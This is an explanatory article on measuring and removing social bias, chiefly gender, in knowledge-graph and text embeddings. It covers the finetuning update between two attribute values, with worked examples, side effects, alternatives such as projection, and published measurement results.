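# Debiasing embeddings by finetuning between two attribute values: method, side effects and alternatives

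## What embeddings are and how they pick up social associations

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents something in a machine-learning model, such as a person, a profession, a word or a whole document. Search engines and recommender systems use embeddings to find related items because software can compare lists of numbers far more easily than it can compare, say, biographies. A model learns its embeddings from data about the world, such as facts in a database, film ratings or ordinary text, and the embeddings tend to reflect regularities in that data, including social ones. If nearly all the bankers in a database are men, the trained model will usually rate a man as more likely to be a banker than an otherwise similar woman.

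Debiasing means weakening such an association. One way is to finetune the vectors (keep adjusting them after the main training ends) so that one value of an attribute, say female, scores higher and another, say male, scores lower. The idea comes from work on knowledge graphs, where it is easiest to follow because every vector stands for a single named thing.

### Triples, vectors and scores

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Albert Einstein, born in, Ulm) or (some person, profession, banker). Das and Soni (2025), in *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata*, extracted 1.32 billion triples about 93 million entities from Wikidata, the open database that serves Wikipedia and its sister projects. Even graphs of that size leave out many facts, and the task of guessing the missing ones is called link prediction.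 Hard rules work poorly for this task. Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016) point out in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* that a man born in Athens is probably Greek but need not be, so the guess has to be a matter of degree.

An embedding model scores how plausible a fact is. It holds one vector $e$ for each entity and one vector $r$ for each relation, and a score function $g(e_h, r, e_t)$ turns the vectors of a head, a relation and a tail into a single number, which is higher for more plausible facts. In many score functions, the relation vector transforms one entity's vector, and a similarity measure then compares the result with the other entity's vector. *PyTorch-BigGraph* (Lerer, Wu and colleagues, 2019), a software library for training on very large graphs, keeps these two steps separate.

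TransE, the simplest of the three models that matter most for this subject, transforms by addition. Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, wanted $e_h + r$ to land close to $e_t$ whenever the triple is true, and they measured closeness by distance. Later work on bias replaced the distance with a dot product (multiply the vectors number by number and add up the results):

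$$g_{\text{TransE}} = (e_h + r)\cdot e_t$$

The change is smaller than it looks. Writing out the squared distance gives

$$\|e_h + r - e_t\|^2 = \|e_h + r\|^2 + \|e_t\|^2 - 2\,(e_h + r)\cdot e_t$$

and if all entity vectors have length one, as Bordes and colleagues require, then for a given person and relation only the last term differs from one candidate profession to the next. Both versions then rank the professions in the same order.

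DistMult multiplies where TransE adds. Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, let the relation vector put a weight on each of the $d$ dimensions:

$$g_{\text{DistMult}} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} e_{h,k}\, r_k\, e_{t,k}$$

Swapping head and tail leaves this sum unchanged, which is awkward for a relation like "father of". ComplEx, the model of Trouillon and colleagues, repairs this by using complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and by flipping the sign of the tail's imaginary part (the bar below):

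$$g_{\text{ComplEx}} = \mathrm{Re}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{d} r_k\, e_{h,k}\, \bar e_{t,k}\Big)$$

Multiplied out, each dimension contributes four ordinary products:

$$\mathrm{Re}(r)\mathrm{Re}(e_h)\mathrm{Re}(e_t) + \mathrm{Re}(r)\mathrm{Im}(e_h)\mathrm{Im}(e_t) + \mathrm{Im}(r)\mathrm{Re}(e_h)\mathrm{Im}(e_t) - \mathrm{Im}(r)\mathrm{Im}(e_h)\mathrm{Re}(e_t)$$

Swapping the head and tail leaves the terms with $\mathrm{Re}(r)$ unchanged but flips the sign of the sum of the terms with $\mathrm{Im}(r)$, so the model can fit relations that hold in only one direction.

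Training begins with random vectors. For each true triple the software makes false ones by replacing the head or the tail with a random entity, and it then adjusts the vectors so that the true triple scores higher and the false ones lower. Yang and colleagues charge a penalty of $\max\{g_{\text{false}} - g_{\text{true}} + 1,\ 0\}$ for each pair, which vanishes once the true triple leads by at least 1. Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019), whose *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings* introduced the finetuning idea, set 1,000 false triples against each true one and minimised

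$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(g_{\text{true}})}{\exp(g_{\text{true}}) + \sum_{i=1}^{1000}\exp(g_{\text{false},i})}$$

Nobody checks that the false triples are false. They are merely random, and in a large graph a random triple almost always is.

Researchers test a trained model by hiding one entity in a known fact, ranking all candidates by the model's scores and recording the rank of the correct one. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of one divided by that rank, so a perfect score is 1. On a benchmark of about 15,000 entities from Freebase, another large graph, Yang and colleagues measured an MRR of 0.35 for DistMult and 0.32 for TransE, so these models' predictions are useful only as guesses.

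### Text embedders

A text embedder is a neural network that turns a passage of text into a vector. A search system runs all its documents through the network in advance, runs the user's query through it when the query arrives, and ranks the documents by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model then writes its answer with the top-ranked documents in front of it.

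Yang and colleagues observed that this is the same kind of mathematics as a graph score. Their formula becomes the cosine if every vector has length one and the only relation, "is relevant to", weights all dimensions equally. But text embedders and graphs differ in two ways that matter later. First, the closeness of two vectors in a text embedder is the score, whereas a graph score also depends on the relation vector. Fisher and colleagues therefore warn against inferring bias from distances in a graph, because a person's vector may be nearer to "nurse" than to "doctor" while the person's vector plus the profession relation is nearer to "doctor". Second, each entity in a graph has its own numbers, which one can change without changing any other entity's, while all texts in an embedder pass through the same network weights.

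### How gender gets into a vector

In the dot-product form of TransE, the triple (Anna, gender, female) has the score $(e_{\text{Anna}} + r_{\text{gender}})\cdot e_{\text{female}}$, which rises fastest when Anna's vector moves in the direction of $e_{\text{female}}$. Each training step on this triple therefore adds a small multiple of the "female" vector to Anna's. When "male" is used as a false tail for Anna, the step also subtracts a small multiple of the "male" vector. After many passes, the vectors of the women in the graph share a component, and the vectors of the men share a different one.

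A profession's vector picks up a gender component from the people who hold that profession. A training step on the triple (Karl, profession, banker) adds a small multiple of $e_{\text{Karl}} + r_{\text{profession}}$ to the vector for "banker". In the copy of Wikidata that Fisher and colleagues used, 6,664 men and 280 women had banker as a profession, so about 96% of these additions included the male component, along with whatever else bankers have in common. For homekeepers, the counts were 322 women and one man.

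Suppose a model predicts professions using vectors with only two dimensions, the first for gender and the second for interest in finance. A man has the vector (0.5, 0.3) and a woman (−0.5, 0.3), so they differ only in gender. If the vector for the profession relation is (0.1, 0.2) and the vector for banker is (0.4, 0.7), the man scores 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.59 and the woman scores −0.4 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.19. The whole gap of 0.40 comes from the first dimension. In real vectors, no single dimension is labelled "gender" and the association is spread over many dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

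The original distance-based TransE also crowds people of the same gender together, as *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Arduini, Noci and colleagues, 2020) describes. Millions of people share just two or three possible tails for the gender relation, and every person's vector plus $r_{\text{gender}}$ can be close to the right tail only if people of one gender have similar vectors. Arduini and colleagues switched to TransH and TransD, two successors of TransE that avoid the crowding by giving an entity a different representation for each relation. A classifier could still tell a person's gender from those vectors 67 to 68% of the time.

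### Why deleting the gender triples is not enough

Removing every gender triple and retraining does not remove gender information from the embeddings, because other facts also indicate gender. A graph without a gender relation may still record that someone played for a women's football club or entered a convent, and training will place people with such facts near one another.

Arduini and colleagues tried the deletion on DBpedia, a graph built from Wikipedia, and report that the vectors still captured gender. In their main experiment, the classifier did better on people with more recorded facts, as one would expect if the information is spread across the whole record.

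Film ratings make a cleaner test because they don't mention gender. Bose and Hamilton (2019), in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, built a graph from about a million ratings by 6,040 users of the MovieLens website, leaving out the users' age, gender and occupation. They then trained a classifier to guess gender from the user vectors. It reached an AUC of 0.712, where AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen man and a randomly chosen woman in the right order, and random guessing would score 0.5. The vectors held less information about age and occupation, which the classifier predicted only a few points better than always guessing the most common group.

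An attacker who sees only the system's output can also exploit the leak. In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Hayder (2026) withheld the gender of a tenth of the users in two film datasets and gave an attacker only the five or ten films that a graph embedding recommended to each of them. After learning from the remaining users how films relate to gender, the attacker guessed correctly 63 to 71% of the time. The same attack on lists of random films was correct 51 to 53% of the time, which is the appropriate baseline because only the recommendations differ.

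### What counts as bias

Vectors carry gender information and predictions use it, but whether that is wrong is a separate question. Fisher and colleagues use a narrow working definition of bias, in which a model is biased if it gives a person a higher or lower score for a profession purely because of gender, with the rest of the vector unchanged. This can be measured without making a moral judgement. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022), a survey of 18 papers on social bias in knowledge graphs, includes that judgement in its definition, under which a representation is biased when it deviates systematically and unfairly in how it treats members of some social group.

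Kraft and Usbeck's central example is a factual graph in which every US president is a man. A model trained on it will predict that people of other genders do not become president. This is false as a statement about who can hold the office, since the law bars nobody on grounds of gender. Kraft and Usbeck conclude that a graph can serve as a record of history and still be a poor basis for inferences about people, and they would rather base those inferences on the world as it should be.

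There is a reasonable case for keeping such associations. If the job is to fill gaps in a historical record, the fact that 96% of the recorded bankers are men is evidence, and a model that ignores it will make more mistakes. Removing associations also requires someone to decide what the world should be like. Fisher and colleagues leave it to whoever uses the model to list the professions that may vary with gender. They note that "nun" is female by definition, while most people would want "nurse" to be neutral. Knowing how a model will be used settles much of the disagreement. For example, Bose and Hamilton describe a film site with a button reading "Please ignore my gender when recommending movies". A user who presses it has a clear claim to recommendations that do not depend on gender, even if the statistics behind them are accurate.

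The appeal to facts is also weakened because the graphs are not representative samples. About 70% of the people in Wikidata are men and 20% are women, according to work that Kraft and Usbeck review, and women face a higher bar for getting a biographical entry. The most common occupation in the graph is researcher, although only about 2% of people in the United States are researchers. Associations learned from such data therefore reflect both history and the interests of the volunteers who recorded it.

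A model that makes more mistakes about one group cannot be defended as factual either, because failing to recognise a woman who is a banker as a banker is an error. Das and Soni hid the professions of people from 21 countries and regions, had a classifier predict them from the vectors, and compared the shares of women and men in each profession whom it identified correctly. The shares differed for a number of professions, and the outcomes also differed between young and old people. This held for TransE, DistMult and two newer models.

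Following earlier work on language technology, Kraft and Usbeck divide the damage into two kinds. Allocational harm is an unfair distribution of opportunities or resources, as when a recruiter's search tool ranks women's CVs lower for a banking job. Representational harm includes insulting, misrepresenting or leaving out a group. For example, a search for notable scientists that returns only men gives a false picture of women in general, even though it takes nothing from any particular woman. The distinction is not sharp. Das and Soni class unequal accuracy as representational harm, but they worry that a tool will be less useful to women, which looks much like unequal distribution of a service.

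The three kinds of remedy are finetuning, projection and retraining. Finetuning shifts existing vectors from one attribute value towards another. Projection removes each vector's component along a chosen direction, such as the one that separates men from women. Retraining builds the vectors from scratch, using either more balanced data or an adversary, an extra model that predicts the attribute from the vectors and adds a penalty during training when it succeeds.

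## The update that raises one attribute's score and lowers the other's

To measure how much a prediction depends on gender, Fisher and colleagues take one person and change only that person's vector, in the direction that raises the model's score for "male" and lowers its score for "female". They use a single person because any two people differ in many facts besides gender. When they compared the scores of Barack and Michelle Obama, "military commander" came out among the most female professions, although the graph had 1,077 male military commanders and no female ones. Kraft and Usbeck's survey describes a more thorough test that flips the person's recorded gender and retrains the whole model, whereas the update needs only a single gradient.

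Fisher and colleagues proposed the update as a way of measuring, in which one records how the scores change and then discards the changed vector. The changed vector can also be kept, and Chuang, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Relational Bias on Knowledge Graphs*, count the method among the ways of debiasing a model. Both uses share the same formula and differ mostly in the size of the step. A measurement can use any small step, while a correction has to move the vector the right distance.

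### One step on two facts

The method starts from a gap between two scores. For person $j$, with vector $e_j$,

$$m = g(e_j, r_{\text{gender}}, e_{\text{male}}) - g(e_j, r_{\text{gender}}, e_{\text{female}})$$

which is positive if the model rates "male" as the more plausible gender. The gradient of $m$ with respect to $e_j$ is a list of slopes, one for each number in the person's vector (200 of them in Fisher and colleagues' models), and each slope gives the rate at which $m$ rises when that number rises. The update moves the vector along the gradient by a step size $\alpha$:

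$$e_j' = e_j + \alpha\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial e_j}$$

A positive $\alpha$ makes the person "more male" by the model's own standard, and a negative one makes the person "more female". Fisher and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01. They then compute the change in the person's score for each profession $p$,

$$\Delta_p = g(e_j', r_{\text{prof}}, e_p) - g(e_j, r_{\text{prof}}, e_p)$$

If $\Delta_p$ is positive for "doctor", making this person more male without deliberately changing anything else has made the model rate them as more likely to be a doctor.

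The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so the update splits into two parts:

$$e_j' = e_j + \alpha\,\frac{\partial g_{\text{male}}}{\partial e_j} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial g_{\text{female}}}{\partial e_j}$$

The first part is a training step that treats the triple ($j$, gender, male) as true, and the second is a training step that treats ($j$, gender, female) as false. *Diversity matters* (2023), which reuses the measure on Wikidata, describes the update as giving the model two batches of triples, one for each gender. The two parts need opposite signs because, if both triples counted as true, the step would pull the person towards both genders at once, and most of the difference between them would cancel.

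How closely this matches a real training step depends on the loss. The penalty of Yang and colleagues produces exactly this step for as long as "male" leads by less than 1, and no step after that. The softmax loss that Fisher and colleagues trained with, restricted to these two triples, becomes $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and one step on it is

$$e_j' = e_j + \frac{\alpha}{1 + e^{m}}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial e_j}$$

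The direction is the same, but the multiplier falls from 0.5 at $m = 0$ to about 0.05 at $m = 3$. Simply resuming training on the two triples will therefore barely move the people the model already scores as clearly male, and will move the others much further.

Lowering the second score matters because the "male" and "female" vectors share a component. Call their midpoint $c$ and their difference $d$, so that $e_{\text{male}} = c + d/2$ and $e_{\text{female}} = c - d/2$. In dot-product TransE, a simpler update that only raised the "male" score would add $\alpha(c + d/2)$ to the person's vector. This would raise the score of every profession that aligns with $c$, whatever its association with gender. Lowering the "female" score as well subtracts $\alpha(c - d/2)$, which removes $c$ exactly. *Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs* (Keidar, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) describes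 the step roughly as the one-sided version, a move towards a single value such as "female".

### TransE and the neutral point

With the dot-product form of TransE the gap becomes

$$m = (e_j + r_{\text{gender}})\cdot e_{\text{male}} - (e_j + r_{\text{gender}})\cdot e_{\text{female}} = (e_j + r_{\text{gender}})\cdot d$$

where $d = e_{\text{male}} - e_{\text{female}}$. The gradient with respect to $e_j$ is just $d$, so the update adds $\alpha d$ to the person's vector. The change in a profession's score is then

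$$\Delta_p = (e_j + \alpha d + r_{\text{prof}})\cdot e_p - (e_j + r_{\text{prof}})\cdot e_p = \alpha\, d\cdot e_p$$

This formula does not depend on the person, so a given step changes the score for "banker" by the same amount for everyone in the graph. Fisher and colleagues average over millions of people, but the average equals the value for any single person. Doubling $\alpha$ doubles every $\Delta_p$ and does not change the order of the professions. In that sense, as Fisher and colleagues note, the result for TransE does not depend on $\alpha$.

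DistMult and ComplEx behave the same way, because both are linear in the person's vector when everything else stays fixed. For DistMult the gradient is $r_{\text{gender}}$ times $d$, dimension by dimension, and

$$\Delta_p = \alpha \sum_k r_{\text{gender},k}\; d_k\; r_{\text{prof},k}\; e_{p,k}$$

A dimension contributes to the change in a profession's score only if the gender and profession relations both put weight on it. A DistMult model could in principle encode gender only in dimensions that the profession relation ignores, and the update would then not change any profession score.

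The size of $\Delta_p$ has no natural unit, since it grows with the lengths of the vectors. On a benchmark drawn from Freebase, Keidar and colleagues measured an average gender score of 1.57 with TransE and 0.01 with RotatE, a model that represents relations as rotations. A step of 0.01 is therefore not a fixed dose of gender. For a correction it makes more sense to choose $\alpha$ from the gap itself. After the update the gap is

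$$m' = (e_j + \alpha d + r_{\text{gender}})\cdot d = m + \alpha\|d\|^2$$

and it is zero when

$$\alpha = -\frac{m}{\|d\|^2}$$

This step moves the person's embedding to the neutral point, where the model scores "male" and "female" equally. It is the shortest step that does so, because moving at right angles to $d$ doesn't change $m$. Taking half the step halves the gap, while doubling the step reverses the gap from $m$ to $-m$.

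### A worked example

Suppose the vectors have three dimensions, "male" is (1, 0, 0), "female" is (−1, 0, 0) and both relation vectors are zero. Then $d$ = (2, 0, 0) and $\|d\|^2 = 4$. A man with the vector (0.6, 0.5, 0.2) has the gap $m$ = 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the neutral step is $\alpha$ = −1.2 / 4 = −0.3. This step adds (−0.6, 0, 0) to his vector, which becomes (0, 0.5, 0.2). The table gives his scores for three professions before the update, at the neutral point and after a step twice as long.

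| Profession | Vector | Before | Neutral ($\alpha$ = −0.3) | Double step ($\alpha$ = −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | (0.5, 0.8, 0) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Nurse | (−0.5, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Baritone | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.59 | 0.05 | −0.49 |

At the neutral point, engineer still leads nurse, but by 0.04 instead of 0.64. The remaining gap comes from the man's other two dimensions, which might stand for his education or his earlier jobs. The update is not meant to change those, so it does not make all professions equally likely.

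Baritone loses the most, 0.54, because its vector has the largest male component. This is arguably a mistake, since a baritone is male by definition, just as a nun is female. But the only information the formula uses about a profession is $d\cdot e_p$, which is large whether the association is a stereotype or part of the definition, so the user still has to list the exceptions.

The double step overshoots. The man's vector is now (−0.6, 0.5, 0.2), the same as the original vector of a woman with his other characteristics, and the model favors him as a nurse by 0.56. Someone might want this reverse bias to offset a bias elsewhere in a system. If it is unintended, the new error is about as large as the old one.

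A subtler mistake is to use the same $\alpha$ for everybody. Suppose the graph also includes the woman just described, with the vector (−0.6, 0.5, 0.2). Before any update, she scores 0.10 for engineer and the man scores 0.70. If both receive the step of −0.3, he falls to 0.40 and she falls to −0.20. The difference is still 0.60, because adding the same vector to every person changes all their scores for engineer by the same amount. Her neutral step is +0.3, which raises her score to 0.40, the same as his after his step. To remove a difference between people, the step has to depend on each person's $m$, in sign as well as in size. A weakly gendered man with 0.2 in the first dimension needs only −0.1, and a step of −0.3 would leave him more female than he had been male.

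### Why distance-based scores need small steps

In the original TransE, which Bourli (2021), in *Bias in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, also uses, the score is $g = -\|e_h + r - e_t\|$. Writing $x$ for $e_j + r_{\text{gender}}$, the gradient of the gap is now

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial e_j} = \frac{e_{\text{male}} - x}{\|e_{\text{male}} - x\|} - \frac{e_{\text{female}} - x}{\|e_{\text{female}} - x\|}$$

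that is, an arrow of length one pointing at "male" minus an arrow of length one pointing at "female". Both arrows turn as the person moves, so the gradient at the starting point is only accurate near the starting point.

With distance scores, the man from the example has a gap of 1.02 and a gradient of (1.54, −0.45, −0.18). The second and third numbers are not zero, even though "male" and "female" differ only in the first dimension, because he lies off the line that joins the two gender vectors and moving directly away from the point (1, 0, 0) takes him further off it. A single step long enough to close the gap puts him at (0, 0.67, 0.27), so the parts of his vector unrelated to gender grow by about a third. Taking many tiny steps and recomputing the gradient after each puts him at about (0, 0.58, 0.23), where those parts have grown by 16%, roughly half as much. With dot-product scores, they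 would have stayed at 0.5 and 0.2.

The crowding that Arduini and colleagues describe also leaves $x$ close to the correct gender vector, which can cause another problem for steps towards a gender. When a man's $x$ almost coincides with "male", the direction from $x$ to "male" can be almost anything, and a step longer than the remaining distance overshoots "male".

Squaring the distance makes the gradient constant again, at $2d$, but the profession scores still bend. If the update moves the person by $s = 2\alpha d$, the change in the score is

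$$\Delta_p = 2\,s\cdot(e_p - e_j - r_{\text{prof}}) - \|s\|^2$$

The last term lowers the score of every profession equally, so it doesn't change their order or affect a system that only ranks them. But if a system accepts a new fact when its score passes a threshold, a long step will make it reject true facts about the person.

Fisher and colleagues give a more general reason for keeping $\alpha$ small when the score function is not linear: the changed vector should stay near the vectors of real people in the graph, because training shapes the scores only in regions where it has placed people's vectors. The same concern seems to apply to large steps in linear models. The formula for $\Delta_p$ still holds far from everyone's vectors, but nothing in the training makes predictions there reliable.

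### Which vectors to change

The update so far moves only the person's vector. An ordinary training step on a gender triple would also move the relation vector and the vectors for "male" and "female". This would be a serious flaw in a correction, because the easiest way to close the gap is to make "male" and "female" identical, which makes $m$ zero for everyone and leaves every profession score unchanged. Chuang and colleagues met this problem in a related method that penalises any difference between a profession's scores for the two genders. The penalty tends to make the gender vectors more similar, so they added a second term to the loss to push those vectors apart.

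Moving people to their neutral points does not change the professions. In the example, engineer keeps its male component of 0.5, so anyone added to the graph later gets biased scores until they are updated too. Chuang and colleagues raise the same objection about the link between a profession and a gender. In their illustration, the probability linking "engineer" to "male" is 0.625, compared with 0.375 for "female", because the graph has more male engineers. Making the people neutral does not change these probabilities, so an application that goes directly from a profession to a gender will still use them.

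Moving people's vectors also erases accurate information about their gender. Bourli objects that someone may later want to know a person's gender, and Keidar and colleagues mention medical data, where it can matter for a diagnosis. A practical answer is to keep both the original and the neutral vectors, and use the neutral ones only for predictions that should not depend on gender.

A less visible remainder comes from the relation vectors, which the example set to zero. At the neutral point it is $e_j' + r_{\text{gender}}$ that has no component along $d$, whereas the profession score uses $e_j' + r_{\text{prof}}$. If the two relation vectors differ along $d$, a tilt is left over:

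$$\frac{\big((r_{\text{prof}} - r_{\text{gender}})\cdot d\big)\,(d\cdot e_p)}{\|d\|^2}$$

If the vector of the profession relation were (0.2, 0, 0), the neutral man would score 0.50 for engineer and 0.26 for nurse, instead of 0.40 and 0.36. The woman would get the same scores, so by Fisher and colleagues' definition there would be no bias between them. But both would score much higher for engineer than for nurse, partly because the engineer vector has a male component.

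Bourli changes the professions' embeddings instead. A triple like (engineer, gender, male) is meaningless, so there is no gap $m$ to use. Bourli takes the difference between the two gender vectors as the direction of bias and subtracts a share $\lambda$ of each profession's component along it, which makes the method a form of projection. With $\lambda = 1$, engineer becomes (0, 0.8, 0) and nurse becomes (0, 0.6, 0.3). The man then scores 0.40 for engineer and 0.36 for nurse, as he did when his embedding was updated instead, and the woman gets the same scores. Both embeddings keep their gender information, and people added later get unbiased scores for these professions without an update.

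The main advantage of this update is that one can choose which professions to correct. Baritone can keep its vector, so the man still scores 0.59 for it and the woman −0.49. But correcting only some professions can change their ranking. Engineer used to be the man's best match, at 0.70. Its score has dropped to 0.40, so baritone is now his best match. For people of the matching gender, professions that keep their gender component move up relative to those that lose it.

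Bourli also argues that going through all the people in a graph is slow, because there may be millions of them. This matters little when measuring bias with a linear score function, since one person gives the same answer as all of them. Correcting professions instead of people does save time, because a graph has far fewer professions. But it corrects only the vectors one thinks to include. The vectors for people, employers, awards and fields of study keep their gender components.

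In TransE, changing the profession relation's single vector does not change the gaps between people's scores for a given profession. The vector adds the same amount to everyone's score, so the man's lead over the woman for engineer stays at 0.60. In DistMult, changing the vector could work because it sets a weight for each dimension, and a weight of zero on the first dimension would remove that dimension from profession predictions. This works only if gender is encoded in a few dimensions that encode little else, which is rarely true of trained models.

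In some models, text embedders among them, there are no separate vectors to move. The graph neural networks that Chuang and colleagues study compute an entity's vector from its neighbours, using weights that all entities share. The update then has to act on the weights $\theta$:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}$$

A step that uses one person's gap also changes the scores of everybody else. To a first approximation, any other score $s$ in the model changes by

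$$\Delta s \approx \alpha\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}$$

which is large when the two depend on the same weights in the same way. The correction can therefore reach people and texts that were not among the finetuning examples, something that neither of the other choices offers without further work. It can equally change scores that nobody meant to change. What stays biased is hard to say in advance. Each example has its own gap, one set of weights has to serve them all, and there is no formula like $-m/\|d\|^2$ that puts everyone at the neutral point together. Bias is most likely to survive where gender shows through cues that the examples lacked, and one finds those cases only by testing for them.

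### More than two values

Gender has two values in these calculations, but nationality has hundreds. For attributes with more than two values, Fisher and colleagues choose a pair, such as Catholic and Muslim, and raise one score while lowering the other.

A score from such a comparison is relative to the other member of the pair. Keidar and colleagues compared England with the United States, the two most common nationalities in their Freebase benchmark. The professions that leaned most towards England were mathematician (0.0160) and biologist (0.0158), and those that leaned most towards the United States were television director (0.0250) and television producer (0.0227). They suggest that a historical stereotype may remain, linking England with science and the United States with entertainment. But the same scores would appear if England were typical in its mathematicians and only the United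 States were unusual. Comparing each country with a third would separate the two explanations. With a linear score function, this requires few comparisons, because the England–France and France–United States scores add up to the England–United States score. For 200 nationalities, 199 comparisons with one reference country determine the scores for all 19,900 pairs.

The alternative that Fisher and colleagues mention is to compare one value with the average of the others. For $n$ values, the gap for value $a$ is

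$$m_a = g(e_j, r, e_a) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} g(e_j, r, e_b)$$

Fisher and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on which other values one includes. Suppose a step towards Swiss raises the score for "banker" by 0.5, while a step towards either of two other nationalities raises it by 0.3. Swiss is then 0.2 above the average of the others. Adding two more nationalities at 0.9 each raises that average to 0.6, so the same Swiss vector now appears biased against banking. Rare nationalities are also a problem because their vectors are learned from few facts and are noisy, yet a plain average gives them as much weight as common ones. Fisher and colleagues note that some weighting may be necessary, and they use only pairs for clarity.

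To get a single score for a whole attribute, Keidar and colleagues averaged the bias scores over all its values. Schwertmann, Kannan Ravi and de Melo (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Bias Measurement in Link Prediction*, point out that Keidar and colleagues do not discuss how this choice affects the meaning of the score. If one compares each value with the average of the others in dot-product TransE, the $n$ directions sum to zero, and so do the $n$ signed scores for any profession. The average is then zero however biased the model is. Taking absolute values first avoids the cancellation, but the result no longer shows which group a profession leans towards.

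Correction gets harder as the number of values grows. Setting two nationalities' scores equal for a person does not make a third equal to them. Setting all $n$ equal means removing up to $n - 1$ directions from the person's vector, and Fisher and colleagues' vectors have only 200 dimensions. With more than 200 nationalities whose differences point in enough independent directions, the only vector that scores all of them equally is $-r_{\text{nationality}}$, which is the same for everyone. Giving everyone that vector would make the model neutral on nationality but erase everything else it had learned about them. In practice, one has to equalize scores for only a few important pairs or accept small gaps.

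For gender, the obstacle is mostly the data. All the work on embeddings that Kraft and Usbeck reviewed treats gender as binary. Fisher and colleagues call fixed gender labels a limitation of how knowledge graphs are built. Schwertmann and colleagues could not analyse other gender identities because a set of 3 million Wikidata facts about people had fewer than 500 for all those identities combined. A vector trained on so few examples gives an unreliable direction for an update. The neutral point cannot replace such a vector because it is only where "male" and "female" score the same, whether both scores are high or low.

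The two-sided form also assumes that the two values are mutually exclusive. As Fisher and colleagues point out, a person may have one nationality, several or none on record. For someone who is both British and American, raising the British score and lowering the American score makes a true fact look less plausible.

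## Using the update to measure bias in knowledge graph embeddings

Fisher and colleagues used the update to measure bias rather than remove it. They averaged each profession's score change over everyone in the graph, so a positive result means that the model associates the profession with men. They then ranked the professions, leaving out nearly all those with fewer than 20 people because their scores are noisy. They worried that someone using a graph model to check new facts might be more likely to reject a true claim that a woman is a politician than the same claim about a man.

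### Why comparing two people fails

The simpler comparison of Barack with Michelle Obama failed because it mixed gender with every other recorded difference between them. It ranked "lawyer" as the most female profession, although both Obamas practised law and the graph had 55,205 male lawyers and 5,691 female ones. It also ranked "ballet dancer" among the 20 most male. When Fisher and colleagues repeated the comparison with Donald and Melania Trump, only three of the 20 most male professions were the same (zoologist, entomologist and ornithologist), and only one of the 20 most female (editor).

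Averaging over many pairs would cancel such accidents, but the difference would partly reflect what the model had learned about people's actual jobs. The average of the men's vectors leans towards "military commander" because some of the men are military commanders. Fisher and colleagues wanted to know whether gender alone changes the score.

The update comes closer to changing gender alone, but does not fully isolate it. Training on the triple (Karl, gender, male) moves Karl's vector, and also moves the vector for "male" towards Karl's vector plus the gender relation. After millions of such steps, the "male" vector has absorbed some of what else the men in the graph have in common, including their jobs. A step towards "male" therefore changes gender as the model has learned it, which includes some of these shared traits.

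### Results for gender

The main experiment used TransE on Wikidata. The table gives some of the results.

| Profession | Leans towards | Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baritone | male | 0.132 | 44 | 0 |
| Banker | male | 0.121 | 6,664 | 280 |
| Engineer | male | 0.103 | 27,333 | 1,124 |
| Priest | male | 0.089 | 21,781 | 270 |
| Nun | female | 0.174 | 8 | 1,754 |
| Homekeeper | female | 0.120 | 1 | 322 |
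| Activist | female | 0.110 | 1,344 | 2,102 |
| Nurse | female | 0.108 | 212 | 1,896 |
| Fashion model | female | 0.098 | 17 | 1,670 |

The scores roughly follow the counts. Priests are 99% men and bankers 96%, yet "banker" has the higher score. Fisher and colleagues say that the cause is hard to trace in such an interconnected graph. One plausible reason is that a priest's other facts, such as a diocese or a seminary, already identify the profession, so gender is less useful in training. The mismatch is larger for "activist", which scores as more female than "fashion model" even though only 61% of activists are women, compared with 99% of fashion models.

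The step of 0.01 is arbitrary, so these numbers are useful for little more than ranking professions. To work out how far being a woman lowers somebody in the banker ranking, one would also need to know the size of the step between a typical man and a typical woman, and the gaps between the scores of competing professions. Fisher and colleagues report neither.

### The "publisher" result

Fisher and colleagues ran the same test on other attributes, including ethnicity, where they compared "Jewish" with "African American". "Publisher" scored 0.122 towards Jewish, although the graph had more African American publishers (18) than Jewish ones (16). They present this as a bias that a simple count would miss.

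Dividing the counts by the size of each group would have revealed the association between "publisher" and Jewish. According to a footnote in the paper, the graph had 1,588 people recorded as Jewish and 16,280 recorded as African American. About 1.0% of the Jewish people were therefore publishers, compared with 0.11% of the African Americans, a ninefold difference. The share of theater directors was also about three times as high among Jewish people, which fits the score of 0.190 towards Jewish even though the graph had only 9 Jewish theater directors and 32 African American ones.

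"Restaurateur" is the only profession in their list of the 20 most Jewish that shares do not explain. It scored 0.089 towards Jewish, but the graph had one Jewish restaurateur and 21 African American ones, so restaurateurs made up twice as large a share of African Americans as of Jewish people. The model may have picked up an indirect association, for example through cities or employers. The score may also be noise, since it depends on a vector learned from very few people. Training the model several times with different random starting vectors would help distinguish between these explanations.

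The ethnicity labels are a weak basis for measuring bias. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, examined 6.5 million people in the database in August 2026 and found a stated ethnicity for only 1.2% of them. The labels also did not appear to be missing at random. A score for "Jewish relative to African American" therefore compares only people whose ethnicity an editor chose to record.

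### Do different models give the same answer?

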